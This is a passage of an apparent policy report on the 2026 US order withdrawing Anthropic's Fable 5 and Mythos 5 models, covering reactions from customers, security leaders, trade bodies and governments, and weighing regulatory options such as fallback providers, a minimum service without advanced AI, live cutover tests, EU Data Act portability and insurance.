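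Anthropic's share of that traffic shrank during June. Some of its customers may have moved because of the order, but a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, came out in the week after the shutdown and gained much of the share Anthropic lost. OpenRouter users have also chosen a service that makes changing models easy, so they are a poor guide to how a bank with one supplier and a monthly approvals committee would respond.

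### What ordinary customers asked for

The executives whom NDTV interviewed advised other companies to diversify, seek protection in contracts and develop more technology at home. They did not call on Washington to restore the models, perhaps because Indian executives have little influence over an American department.

American companies had better access to the people in charge, but many were also cautious. Defense One's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic's AI model* (2026) describes companies that did not sign the open letter but were confused by the order and wanted clear communication with the White House. An unnamed industry source spoke of "general unease" about officials using export controls to gain leverage over AI companies, and hoped that Anthropic and the White House would settle their differences quickly. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown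 Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) also reported that developers and their customers were concerned about the government's readiness to intervene.

The silence of Anthropic's customers looks much like that of American companies in China during the trade war, most of which stayed quiet although the tariffs hurt them. The customers may have stayed quiet because Opus 4.8 was good enough, because they had barely started using Fable 5, or because they did not want to argue publicly with the administration over national security. Testing these explanations would require comparing firms that had a working fallback with similar firms that did not, but in June nearly every customer had the same fallback.

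### The security leaders' open letter

The most visible opposition came from computer security professionals. On June 14, a group led by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, published a letter asking Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the order. More than 40 people had signed by that evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). When SC Media counted, there were 126 signers, including at least 26 current or former heads of security and 21 chief executives.

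Press reports tended to identify the signatories by their employers. BNN Bloomberg's *Cyber leaders urge U.S. to lift curbs on Anthropic's security models* (2026), for example, mentioned leaders at Nvidia and Adobe. The Nvidia signatory Axios named is a security researcher, and Adobe's is a vice-president for software security. Their signatures are good evidence of what prominent specialists thought, but they don't establish that either company opposed the order. Still, an employee of a large company would probably hesitate to sign if the company strongly disagreed.

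The signatories already used other models, so none of them had to stop work. They called models of the Mythos class "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and wrote that the capability that prompted the order was also available in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own Opus and Sonnet models, and Kimi 2.7, a Chinese open-weight model.

The signatories' main reason for reversing the order was that substitutes existed, although supporters of fallbacks would expect people with substitutes to care less about a withdrawal. The signatories argued that if attackers could get the same help elsewhere, taking Fable 5 away from defenders achieved nothing. Users and independent experts raised this objection, as well as the provider.

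Zack Korman, a co-founder of the AI security start-up Embroidery, complained that the letter's statements contradicted each other. The signatories wrote that the order had taken "the best models away from defenders", which is hard to reconcile with their view that several other models could do the same thing. But a model can be the best overall and still be no better than others at the particular task that worried the government. Stamos made roughly this distinction when he told Axios that Fable 5, like other models, could demonstrate that a flaw was real, but that only the Mythos models could turn such a demonstration into a complete attack without human help.

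That is a better argument for returning Fable 5 than for returning Mythos 5, and the signatories wanted both. Korman also noted that most defenders could not use Mythos 5 anyway, because Anthropic restricted it to Glasswing members. Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist who also opposed the order, accused some signatories of playing down Mythos's offensive abilities after presenting them as a threat.

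Many signatories had a commercial interest. Joe Levy, the chief executive of the security company Sophos, wrote that the most capable models are essential to finding flaws before attackers do, and a company that sells protection would want the best tools. For these users, Opus 4.8 may have provided less of Fable 5's value than it did for a firm drafting letters, because a small loss in capability can matter a great deal to someone racing attackers to find flaws.

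Besides objecting to the losses, they wanted officials to base AI rules on scientific evidence, make them through a democratic process, give companies time to fix problems, and restrict models no more than safety required. AI Village, a group that helped draft the letter, acknowledged in *On Fable and Export Controls* that states have a right to regulate companies, but asked for a more transparent process. A fallback does not address these objections, though solid published evidence that Fable 5 was unusually dangerous might have.

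More people might have signed the letter if Opus 4.8 had not remained available. If Anthropic had been forced to disable everything it sold, hospitals and retailers might have joined the security specialists. The letter shows only that people with good substitutes may still publicly oppose a withdrawal when they think it is mistaken and objecting takes only an email.

### Trade bodies and Congress

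The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, wrote its own open letter against what it called an "unprecedented action", as Chandler reported. This put some members in an odd position, because Amazon's researchers had found the bypass that led to the order, and Google, which sells models that compete with Anthropic's, could have gained customers from the order.

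The letter suggests that the association's leaders, at least, feared receiving the next such order more than they wanted a few weeks' extra business. Members also gave up very little by objecting through the association.

On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). They asked which law he relied on, what technical evaluations supported the order, and whether other models had the same capability. They also asked whether anyone had first asked Anthropic to pause voluntarily and what it would take to restore access, but they did not ask him to reverse the order.

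One of the four was Ted Lieu, who introduced the AI Kill Switch Act five weeks later, so he evidently did not object to withdrawing models in general. Counting him and Stamos together as opponents of the June order would obscure this difference and make emergency withdrawal look less popular than it is.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, answered one of the procedural questions in July. He told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Whether or not he was right about the law, critics can more easily present a decision as arbitrary when one department makes it alone.

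Anthropic has tried to make the next such argument more technical. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies, it began to draft a common scale for how serious a bypass of a model's safeguards is. Anthropic proposed four criteria:

- how much the bypass adds to what people can already do with other tools
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how much effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
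- how easily someone could obtain the technique

By Anthropic's account, the bypass in Amazon's report would score very low on the scale's first criterion, because weaker models could do the same. The scale would guide companies but would not bind a government. Still, if officials and developers had agreed on such a scale before June, Lutnick and his critics would have had to argue about a score.

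### Foreign governments

Foreign governments lost access like everyone else, and some had more at stake than a typical business. Anthropic had been discussing access to Mythos with the EU's cybersecurity agency only days before the order, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Anthropic said no other model matched Mythos 5 at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Opus 4.8 was a much weaker substitute in a security agency's work than in writing a bank's letters.

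The British government lobbied for an exemption. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* relays a Telegraph report in which a source said there was "zero chance" of special treatment. Officials indicated that they were more likely to relax the order for all countries at once, which is roughly what happened. Bertuzzi (2026) reported for Euronews that the European Commission had criticised discriminatory practices and said it was assessing the consequences for users in the EU.

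President Macron of France explored whether "trusted partners" could have access to Anthropic's models at a G7 summit on June 17, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). EU and American officials discussed a similar scheme. Like the American companies that asked for tariff exclusions, these governments mostly sought better treatment for themselves, and none of their proposals would have stopped the United States from withdrawing a model.

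The pattern offers some support for the idea that those without a substitute are more likely to object. The governments had no equivalent to Mythos 5 and lobbied at the highest level, whereas most businesses had Opus 4.8 and did not. Marc Warner, chief executive of the British AI company Faculty, said in *'This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be'* (Birchall, 2026) that Europe had no ready alternative to American AI. However, governments negotiate with each other constantly, so lobbying takes them little extra effort, and they would have reason to object to an ally treating them as a security risk even if they had a substitute.

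Canada is an exception. Although it was cut off just as Britain was, its prime minister, Mark Carney, publicly recommended a fallback. He said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be wrong not to "build out and diversify", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026).

### OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-5.6

On June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released its new flagship model, GPT-5.6, to a limited group. The government had asked the company to restrict it to vetted partners, according to DW, and officials approved each one. OpenAI described such government reviews as unsustainable.

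A firm that had lost Fable 5 could still use GPT-5.5, but it could not simply move to the newest model from Anthropic's main competitor. Two companies that look like independent suppliers had restricted their best models within two weeks, under pressure from the same government.

The restriction on GPT-5.6 drew less opposition than the withdrawal of Fable 5, though the comparison is rough. No deployer had built anything on GPT-5.6, so none could say its work had stopped, and the most prominent complaint came from the company that made it. Fable 5 had been public for three days, and its withdrawal drew an open letter with 126 signatures and diplomatic approaches from several countries. Some of the difference must be due to the surprise and breadth of the June 12 order. But it fits the general expectation that a model is easier to hold back than to remove, and it suggests that developers and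 governments should look hard for dangers before release, when nobody yet needs a fallback.

### The Pentagon's order to contractors

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon earlier in the year involved customers who had used Claude for much longer. Anthropic had barred the use of its models in autonomous weapons and surveillance. On February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to phase out the company's products within six months. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which it had never done to an American company. Contractors had to stop using Claude in their work for the military.

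The dispute was over the terms of use, and Claude stayed on sale to everyone else, so this was not an emergency withdrawal as defined earlier. The contractors still faced the same practical problem as a deployer that loses access to its model, and some were better prepared than others.

| | Pentagon's designation | Commerce Department's order |
|---|---|---|
| Main dispute | Anthropic's limits on military uses | A bypass of safeguards, and possible use by foreign military intelligence |
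| Models affected | All Claude models | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Who had to stop | Federal agencies, and contractors in their military work | In practice, everyone |
| Notice | Up to six months for federal agencies | About 90 minutes |
| Anthropic's response | Lawsuits | Negotiation |

The weapons manufacturer Lockheed Martin said it would follow the government's direction and expected little disruption because it did not depend on any single AI vendor. Supporters of fallbacks hope for this kind of response, and it is probably the clearest example from 2026 of a deployer linking its acceptance of such an order to its alternatives. But it is only one statement, and Lockheed earns most of its revenue from the American government, so it would very likely have complied without complaint even if replacing Claude had been expensive.

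Palantir had more to replace, because it had built Claude into software it sells to defence and intelligence agencies. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, said in March that Palantir's products still used Claude and would probably work with other models in future. This deeper integration seems to have slowed the switch, but Palantir did not publicly oppose the order. It too depends heavily on government customers, and its case suggests that such dependence can keep a company from objecting publicly, whatever its fallback.

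Microsoft, which sells Claude within some of its products and has invested in Anthropic, filed a brief in March asking a judge to suspend the designation temporarily. It warned that contractors would otherwise have to change their products immediately, and argued that a pause would allow a more orderly transition. One would expect a similar request from a firm whose exit plan takes weeks to carry out. With a tested substitute, Microsoft might not have been able to make that argument, but it would still have had an interest in Anthropic's success.

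The trade associations focused on the precedent. On March 4, SIIA and three other associations told the president that they were concerned about the effect on the whole technology sector, not the treatment of one company (TechNet, *Letter to the President*, 2026). CCIA (2026), one of the four, announced the letter the same day. The associations predicted that designating any American company in this way would have unintended consequences. Better fallbacks for their members would again have done little to reassure them, because the members feared becoming the supplier that everyone else was told to drop.

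Anthropic sued on March 9. On March 26 a federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction suspending the designation while the case continued, and found that it probably violated the company's right to free speech. The Pentagon had also relied on a second statute, and Anthropic had to challenge its use in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. On April 8 that court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. Contractors therefore had conflicting rulings on whether they could use Claude.

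In June Anthropic asked the California judge for summary judgment, a final decision without a trial. MLex's *Tech trade groups back Anthropic in fight against 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026) reports that CCIA and other groups supported the request. They argued that the government had turned a disagreement about contract terms into a security finding that affects the entire industry. After meeting Amodei at the G7, Trump said he no longer considered the company a national security threat, which may have reduced the urgency. There seems to have been no final ruling since.

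Anthropic sued over the order that gave some of its customers six months but negotiated over the June order that gave it 90 minutes, so disruption to customers cannot have decided its response. The designation threatened its government business for as long as it lasted, and Anthropic could have ended it only by giving up limits it considered important. In June, it could restore its product by improving a filter.

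### How banks diversified after June

Banks were not prominent in the campaign against the June order, and SC Media's list of notable signatories includes no bank executives. The trade publication Risk.net reported in *Anthropic curbs and cost fears spur banks to shop around for AI* that the restrictions were pushing banks outside the United States to look for more suppliers, because they feared abruptly losing access to advanced models again. Some European regulators had also raised concerns in private about banks' reliance on a few providers.

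The banks' second motive was the rising cost of AI. A bank that adds a cheaper provider for routine work may accidentally gain a fallback that could be useful. But it would have chosen the provider for its price, and might never have checked whether the provider could take over credit assessments. The report does not establish how many banks changed suppliers or how many only talked about it.

Consultants gave similar advice to companies in general. In *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell*, published three days after the shutdown, Mesaglio, D'Hoinne and colleagues (2026) urged executives to develop fallback plans and reduce their exposure to decisions by foreign governments. Reducing that exposure is expensive, and Mistral, the leading European developer, still trails its American rivals. In a survey by the cloud company CUDO Compute, cited by Birchall,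 43 percent of organisations said that cost and performance outweighed such concerns in deciding where to run AI. Warner thought this was still true of most executives he spoke to after the shutdown.

The timing is a little embarrassing for European banks, because DORA already required them to identify alternatives for important services. If they had done this thoroughly for AI, they should have been able to use their exit plans in June instead of looking for new providers. The rule may have helped in less visible ways, for instance by making sure that someone at each bank knew which contracts to check. But some banks seem to have acted only after a model was actually withdrawn, even though the withdrawal was mild and they had hardly used the model.

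That motivation may not last. A second provider costs money every month, and Fable 5 came back in less than three weeks. The overlapping outages in September will have reminded banks why they wanted an alternative. But if a few quiet years follow, some may let the second contract lapse, as DuPont dropped its research on substitutes once it stopped expecting new rules.

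## What a rule made for emergency withdrawal would need

A permanent legal duty to keep a second AI provider could stop banks from dropping theirs after a few years without an incident. Existing rules contain no such duty. They are meant to protect the continuity of a firm's services, partly by keeping the old supplier working while the firm switches to a new one. But a rule meant to make emergency withdrawal easier would have to prepare firms to lose a model at a few hours' notice.

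The most valuable requirement would probably be for firms to maintain a minimum service that runs without advanced AI, because that service would still work if every comparable model became unavailable. Requiring a second provider would cost more and help in fewer cases.

### Which firms to cover

DORA covers only finance, but some people in British industry want fallbacks in other sectors too. ITPro's *A big tech taskforce has unveiled a blueprint for UK AI leadership* describes the recommendations of Project SAIL, a taskforce backed by senior executives at Microsoft, Cisco and BT. The taskforce wants the government to require fallbacks for public services that rely on hosted frontier models, the most advanced kind, starting with healthcare. This is a sensible place to start because a hospital that loses its AI may harm patients.

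A rule could base its threshold on potential harm. It could borrow DORA's idea of a critical or important function and apply it to any work whose interruption might injure people or stop an essential service. That definition would cover a hospital's triage software but not a retailer's product descriptions. But each organisation would have to classify its own uses and would be tempted to call them unimportant.

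The threshold could also depend on how heavily a firm uses AI, which would single out those with the most to lose from a withdrawal. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, suggests that such a rule could be quite narrow. Almost half of the firms reported ten or fewer AI systems, while the ten heaviest users had 43 percent of all the systems, according to Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026). Those ten also had 62 percent of the systems that firms rated as highly material, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The figures describe only the firms that answered, but a rule for a few dozen large users could plausibly reach most of the important systems in British finance.

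Either threshold could miss software vendors. A company with 30 employees may supply an AI product to 200 hospitals, so a rule based on size would exempt it. The rule would also have to count the functions that a vendor's customers perform.

### A deadline in hours

A bank whose exit plan takes ten weeks can fairly claim to comply with DORA. A new rule could require, for example, that a firm resume its urgent work within four hours and most of the rest within three days.

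Firms would seldom choose such a deadline for themselves. In the earlier example, a tested fallback saved a bank €1,575,000 in an 18-day withdrawal. If the bank expects a 5 percent chance of such a withdrawal each year, the fallback is worth about €79,000 a year to it (0.05 × 1,575,000). If keeping the fallback ready costs €200,000 a year, the bank will sensibly go without it. A mandate would then cost the bank a net €121,000 a year, and would be justified only if other people gained at least that much from officials being able to act ten weeks sooner. The gain could easily be that large if the model were dangerous enough, but nobody has good estimates of it.

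Short deadlines carry two further risks. A rushed firm may skip checks on its new model for accuracy or bias, so the deadline makes sense only for a fallback that the firm has already approved. Firms may also treat the four hours as a right to four hours' notice, so the law would have to state that a developer or government can withdraw a model before a firm's deadline has passed.

### Independence of the model, the cloud and the owner

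If a rule only required two suppliers, a firm could comply by buying the same model directly from its developer and through a cloud company. The rule would have to require a fallback with a different model, developer and cloud company.

Every added condition removes candidates. Only one of Verint's eleven candidates met all its needs. If a regulator had also required an unconnected developer and cloud company, Verint might have found none.

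The most expensive condition would be that the fallback provider's owner is outside the reach of the government that controls the first provider. The EU is considering a similar condition in its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, whose highest tiers require a provider to be under European ownership and control. *Protecting Sovereignty Through Partnership*, a report by the British technology trade association techUK, estimates that excluding British companies would cost the UK economy between £19.55 billion and £22.34 billion over five years. techUK lobbies for those companies, and its figure measures lost British business rather than the cost to a European bank. But a strict nationality test would exclude some suppliers that a bank has good reason to trust.

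A cheaper option is to make providers disclose what they depend on and let the firm and its supervisor judge the risk. The EU's Data Act already requires cloud providers to publish the jurisdiction that governs the infrastructure for each service, according to NORDIA Law's *What Does Cloud Switching Under The Data Act Require Of Providers* (2026). That information would be useful but incomplete, because a model may run on machines in Frankfurt while its developer has to obey orders from the US government.

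### A minimum service without advanced AI

If a whole class of AI models is withdrawn, an organisation can be sure of only its staff and ordinary software. A rule could require each covered organisation to name the work that must continue and show that it can do this work without a modern AI model. For a bank, this work might include urgent loans and complaints with a legal deadline.

The cost is mostly wages. The bank in the earlier example had enough loan officers for 40 of its 400 daily applications. If a supervisor wanted it to handle 100, it would need two and a half times as many officers, or a scorecard that could decide the simple cases. The officers could do other work in normal times, but they would need regular practice. These measures would use up part of the saving that led the bank to adopt AI, so firms would probably resist this element more than any other. A regulator should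 keep the list of protected work short.

### Live tests and reports

Wraight reports that 24 percent of survey respondents at British financial firms claimed deep knowledge of the AI systems they buy, compared with 77 percent for those they build. Most relied on the vendor's assurances and the contract. A firm cannot learn from either how it would cope without the vendor. Lewis Silkin notes that only a minority had tested exit plans for their cloud services, many of which they considered critical and hard to replace.

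A new rule could require firms to switch live work to their fallback once a year and report to the supervisor how long the fallback needed to take over and what share of the work it then did. Some customers would get worse service during the test. A firm might schedule the test for a quiet Sunday to improve its figures, so the supervisor could choose the date instead. The supervisor could also ask several large firms to switch in the same hour, since testing firms one at a time reveals little about capacity limits.

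British regulators already have part of what such a rule would need. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA wants firms to stress-test their AI systems and plan for failure, and that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. Firms could include failed cutover tests in the same reports.

A rule on AI should specify who receives the test reports in an emergency. Whoever decides to withdraw a model needs to know that night which hospitals and payment companies could not cope without it, and the reports would be of little help if they stayed with a bank supervisor. In Switzerland, the results of the rehearsal for Credit Suisse never reached the committee that included the finance minister.

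### Duties on AI providers

Some preparation, most clearly keeping an older model available, is cheaper for one provider than for its thousands of customers. In June 2026 most of Anthropic's customers could return to Opus 4.8 because the company still offered it. A rule could require providers to keep at least one earlier model running for a year after they replace it. Providers would have to set aside computers for the older model and keep fixing its security flaws. The rule would also need to let them withdraw it if it posed the same danger as the new one.

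Notice helps in planned exits. Solicitors Journal's *Contracting for AI in financial services outsourcing* recommends that contracts with suppliers that use AI set a minimum notice period before a model change, give the customer a test version, and let the customer postpone a change that carries unacceptable risk. These terms work well for ordinary upgrades, but in an emergency the right to postpone could let a customer delay the withdrawal of an unsafe model, so it needs an exception for withdrawals on safety grounds.

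A provider might still be able to warn customers that it is investigating a serious problem, before it knows whether it will have to withdraw the model. Even one day's notice could give hospitals time to call in staff. But an early warning may alert attackers to a weakness, and if many customers switch at once, they may overload the fallback providers, possibly over a false alarm. A confidential warning to the operators of essential services seems a reasonable compromise.

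The UK government's plan for AI in finance calls for assessing critical AI and cloud providers under the critical third parties regime. techUK's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* says this could eventually extend to frontier model developers, although the government's plan does not say so directly. The Treasury has designated four companies so far: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle.

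### Whether the EU Data Act covers hosted AI models

Existing law covers portability, the ability to take one's data and settings elsewhere, more than any other provider duty. The EU's Data Act has given customers of "data processing services" a right to switch since September 12, 2025. It applies to customers in any industry, including hospitals and public agencies, so its scope is much broader than DORA's.

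The Data Act probably covers a model that a business uses through an API, though no court has settled the question. It defines a data processing service as on-demand network access to a shared pool of computing resources that the customer can quickly scale up or down. The European Commission's *FAQ Data Act versione 1.4 22 gennaio 2026* (2026) says the definition includes online software with these characteristics. It adds that someone who only uses a function of such a service, for example by listening to music, may not count as its customer.

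*The EU Data Act and Generative AI*, by the Maltese lawyer Gauci (2026), applies this to AI. It treats a company that pays for each token a model processes, and can increase its use at will, as in substance buying computing power. Someone who uses a consumer chatbot is buying answers and is more like the music listener. *SaaS, IaaS & AIaaS* (Götz, 2026) likewise treats on-demand AI as a kind of online software that the Act covers, and the German regulator's page *data processing service* (Bundesnetzagentur) describes the definition as open to future technology. Lawyers disagree more about heavily customised products. Some argue that the Act doesn't cover them because a customer cannot start using them quickly, while others argue that it does if the customer can scale them up and down after the setup.

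Coverage would not help much in an emergency, because switching can take months and Anthropic had about 90 minutes in June 2026. According to NORDIA Law, the contract may require up to two months' notice before a switch. The provider then has up to 30 days to complete it, or seven months if a faster move is technically unfeasible, and the customer gets at least 30 more days to retrieve data. NORDIA advises providers to plan for a total of roughly four months.

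The Act is written for cases where the customer wants to leave and the provider can still serve it. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, the provider must support the customer's exit strategy and continue the service during the switch. A customer partway through a switch could therefore argue that the developer has to keep a dangerous model running. DORA's transition period creates the same problem.

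The customer can also take only some things with it. NORDIA Law writes that prompts, uploaded documents and the model's answers normally count as exportable data, but that it is unclear whether embeddings and fine-tuned models do. Gauci finds no way for the customer to get the model's weights. The European Commission adds that a provider need not help rebuild the service at a competitor. The customer still has to make another model work with the material it gets back.

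The Act makes preparation cheaper because, from January 12, 2027, providers may not charge for switching. It would help more if customers could export everything regularly, before they wanted to leave, so that a sudden withdrawal didn't trap their data. The Commission has to evaluate the Act by September 12, 2028 (EUR-Lex), which would be a natural time to propose this. The EU is also negotiating amendments that Götz expects to lighten the duties for customised software under older contracts. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported that the member states agreed their position on the wider package in October 2026, when the European Parliament had yet to agree its own.

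### Compensation and insurance

A government could compensate firms for their losses instead of making them prepare. No government seems to have proposed this for AI. Compensation would reduce a firm's reasons to object at least as directly as a fallback does, and it would also work for start-ups with no good substitute.

But full compensation could be very expensive. If 2,000 firms each lost €1.8 million in an 18-day withdrawal, it would cost €3.6 billion, and officials might hesitate to withdraw the model. Firms that expected full compensation would also have no financial reason to build a fallback. A fixed payment would preserve that incentive. If the government paid every firm €225,000, which is what a firm with a tested fallback loses in the example, a prepared firm would have its loss covered and an unprepared one would still lose €1,575,000. The total would fall to €450 million.

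Insurance would spread the cost without using public money, but current policies look poorly suited to emergency withdrawal. Hinton (2026), in *One AI Failure, Four Policies*, reports that the insurer AXA XL lists an outage at a critical AI provider among four scenarios for AI losses, but does not say which kind of policy would pay. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) warns that a $5 million cyber policy may pay only $500,000 for an AI claim. With a €500,000 cap, the unprepared bank would recover just over a quarter of its loss.

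Insurers have a deeper problem with withdrawals. A withdrawal hits all of a model's customers on the same day, so insurers cannot rely on most of them avoiding a loss, as they can with homeowners insured against unconnected fires. Some policies already exclude a single AI failure that affects many customers. An executive at the insurance broker Aon, cited by Infosecurity Magazine, thought the industry could absorb one loss of $400 million but not 10,000 related claims from one provider's error.

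Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 exclusions for generative AI that insurers had filed in 49 American states by mid-2026. This evidence of insurers' caution is less relevant here because the exclusions concern liability for harming others, not a firm's own lost income. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four government interventions to build a stronger American market for AI insurance. If one develops, insurers could charge less to firms that pass a live test, which would reward preparation without a mandate. Essential services would still need a working fallback, because neither insurance nor compensation can replace patient care while a hospital's system is down.

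### Cost, duplication and small firms

Banks have already objected to the expansion of supplier rules in the EBA's 2025 draft guidelines. Their objections concerned services other than technology, so they apply to AI only by analogy. EACB (2025), which represents 2,400 co-operative banks, complained that the draft went well beyond outsourcing and would burden small banks with registers and assessments out of proportion to the risk. It wanted three years instead of two to amend existing contracts, because many small banks have long-term contracts.

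BPFI (2025), the Irish banking federation, worried that banks might end up classifying the same work twice. Banks had built their method for identifying critical functions around DORA, and the draft added further criteria. These were officially optional, but the federation argued that supervisors often treat such guidance as binding.

These complaints raise fair concerns about how to write a rule, but they are weaker as objections to having one. Both associations mainly opposed applying the requirements to large numbers of low-risk contracts and asked for a focus on the suppliers that matter. A rule for emergency withdrawal could use DORA's classification and register, and cover only a few functions at each firm. Some of their concerns would remain, because a live test costs a bank much more than adding a column to a register.

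Michelle Bowman, the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favours restraint on broader grounds. In a July 2026 speech reported by CNA, she called for "a lighter supervisory and regulatory touch" for lower-risk uses of AI. On the same day the ECB gave banks until October 31 to submit plans against AI-enabled cyberattacks, while the governor of the Bank of England, Andrew Bailey, said he was not in the business of "issuing edicts". None of them was discussing exit plans. Bowman's principle would allow strict requirements where a bank uses AI for credit decisions and almost none where it uses AI to draft letters, though she would presumably want to give banks considerable freedom in how they meet them.

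The argument against a purely voluntary approach is that a bank considers only its own losses, so it has no reason to spend another €121,000 a year to help officials protect other people sooner.

Small firms pose a harder problem because much of the cost of a fallback is fixed. A bank with 50 employees needs roughly the same contract review and test questions as one with 5,000. Exempting small firms would be simple and would rarely change how politically difficult a withdrawal is. Where a small firm's service is essential, the duty could fall on its software vendor, which can build one fallback for hundreds of customers. Small banks might welcome that. Ni (2026), in *What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI*, reports that executives at American community banks want regulatory standards to account for the added risk they take on by relying on vendors for AI. But all of the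 vendor's customers would then depend on the same fallback, and they would all lose it at once if it failed.

### Whether a two-provider rule would entrench the largest companies

A bank that has to add a second AI provider will probably pick another large one, because its lawyers know the company and it has the most machines. Suppose 100 banks have one provider each. Sixty use company A, 30 use company B and ten use a small developer, so the two large companies have 90 percent of the contracts. If every bank must add a second provider and chooses A or B, the large companies' share rises to 95 percent, or 190 of 200 contracts.

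The market is already concentrated. In the 2026 British survey, the three largest companies that offer models through an API accounted for 54 percent of the relationships (Lewis Silkin), up from 44 percent in 2024, although the group of respondents changed between the surveys. If the same few companies won more contracts, they would also have more customers with a reason to defend them.

techUK has put forward a different way to give firms alternatives. Its November 2026 report, which techUK's *The Sovereignty Dividend* (2026) introduces, argues that a financial firm can stay in control without owning its technology, provided it has the capability and the choice to change suppliers "at proportionate cost". Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026) lists among the recommendations contract terms for the withdrawal of a model and more consistent assessment of suppliers.

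Easier assessment partly addresses the objection about entrenchment. Each bank now examines each supplier separately, and a small developer can hardly afford to go through that a hundred times. The British government's plan for AI in finance proposes a voluntary scheme in which one qualified assessor examines a provider and regulators accept the certificate as evidence of basic checks. In the example, some of the 100 banks might then choose the small developer as their fallback, though it would still need enough computers to serve them all on the same day.

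techUK's members sell technology, so they would gain from a market in which customers buy from more suppliers. Its proposals would make a fallback cheaper to obtain, but a bank could still decide to do without one. A regulator could combine the two approaches by setting the deadline and the minimum service in law and leaving the firm to choose how to meet them. That would avoid forcing every firm to buy from a second large provider, at the price of more work for the supervisor, who would have to judge many different arrangements.

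### What would help in each kind of withdrawal

The elements of such a rule differ a good deal in how many kinds of withdrawal they would help with.

| Element | One model | One provider | Whole class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider keeps an older model available | Yes | No | Only if it falls outside the class |
| Independent fallback provider | Yes, but often unnecessary | Yes, if it has capacity | Only if its model falls outside the class |
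| Regular export of data and prompts | A little | Yes | A little |
| Minimum service without advanced AI | Rarely needed | Yes, until the fallback is ready | Yes |
| Live test | Block one model | Block the provider | Block all comparable models |
| Fixed compensation | Yes | Yes | Yes, but at the greatest cost |

The cheapest adequate rule for the loss of one model would require the provider to keep an older model running. Most customers who had already tested the older model could then switch to it the same day without a second contract.

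A provider-wide withdrawal is the case that justifies paying for an independent fallback provider on a different cloud. Competitors are unlikely to have enough capacity for everyone, so a regulator could require only the heaviest users and essential services to have a fallback provider and reserve capacity with it. Other firms would run a reduced service while they wait.

If a government withdrew a whole class of models, the bank would have only its scorecard and the loan officers it had kept. A rule that required two providers and nothing else would leave it without the scorecard or the loan officers when the danger was probably greatest.
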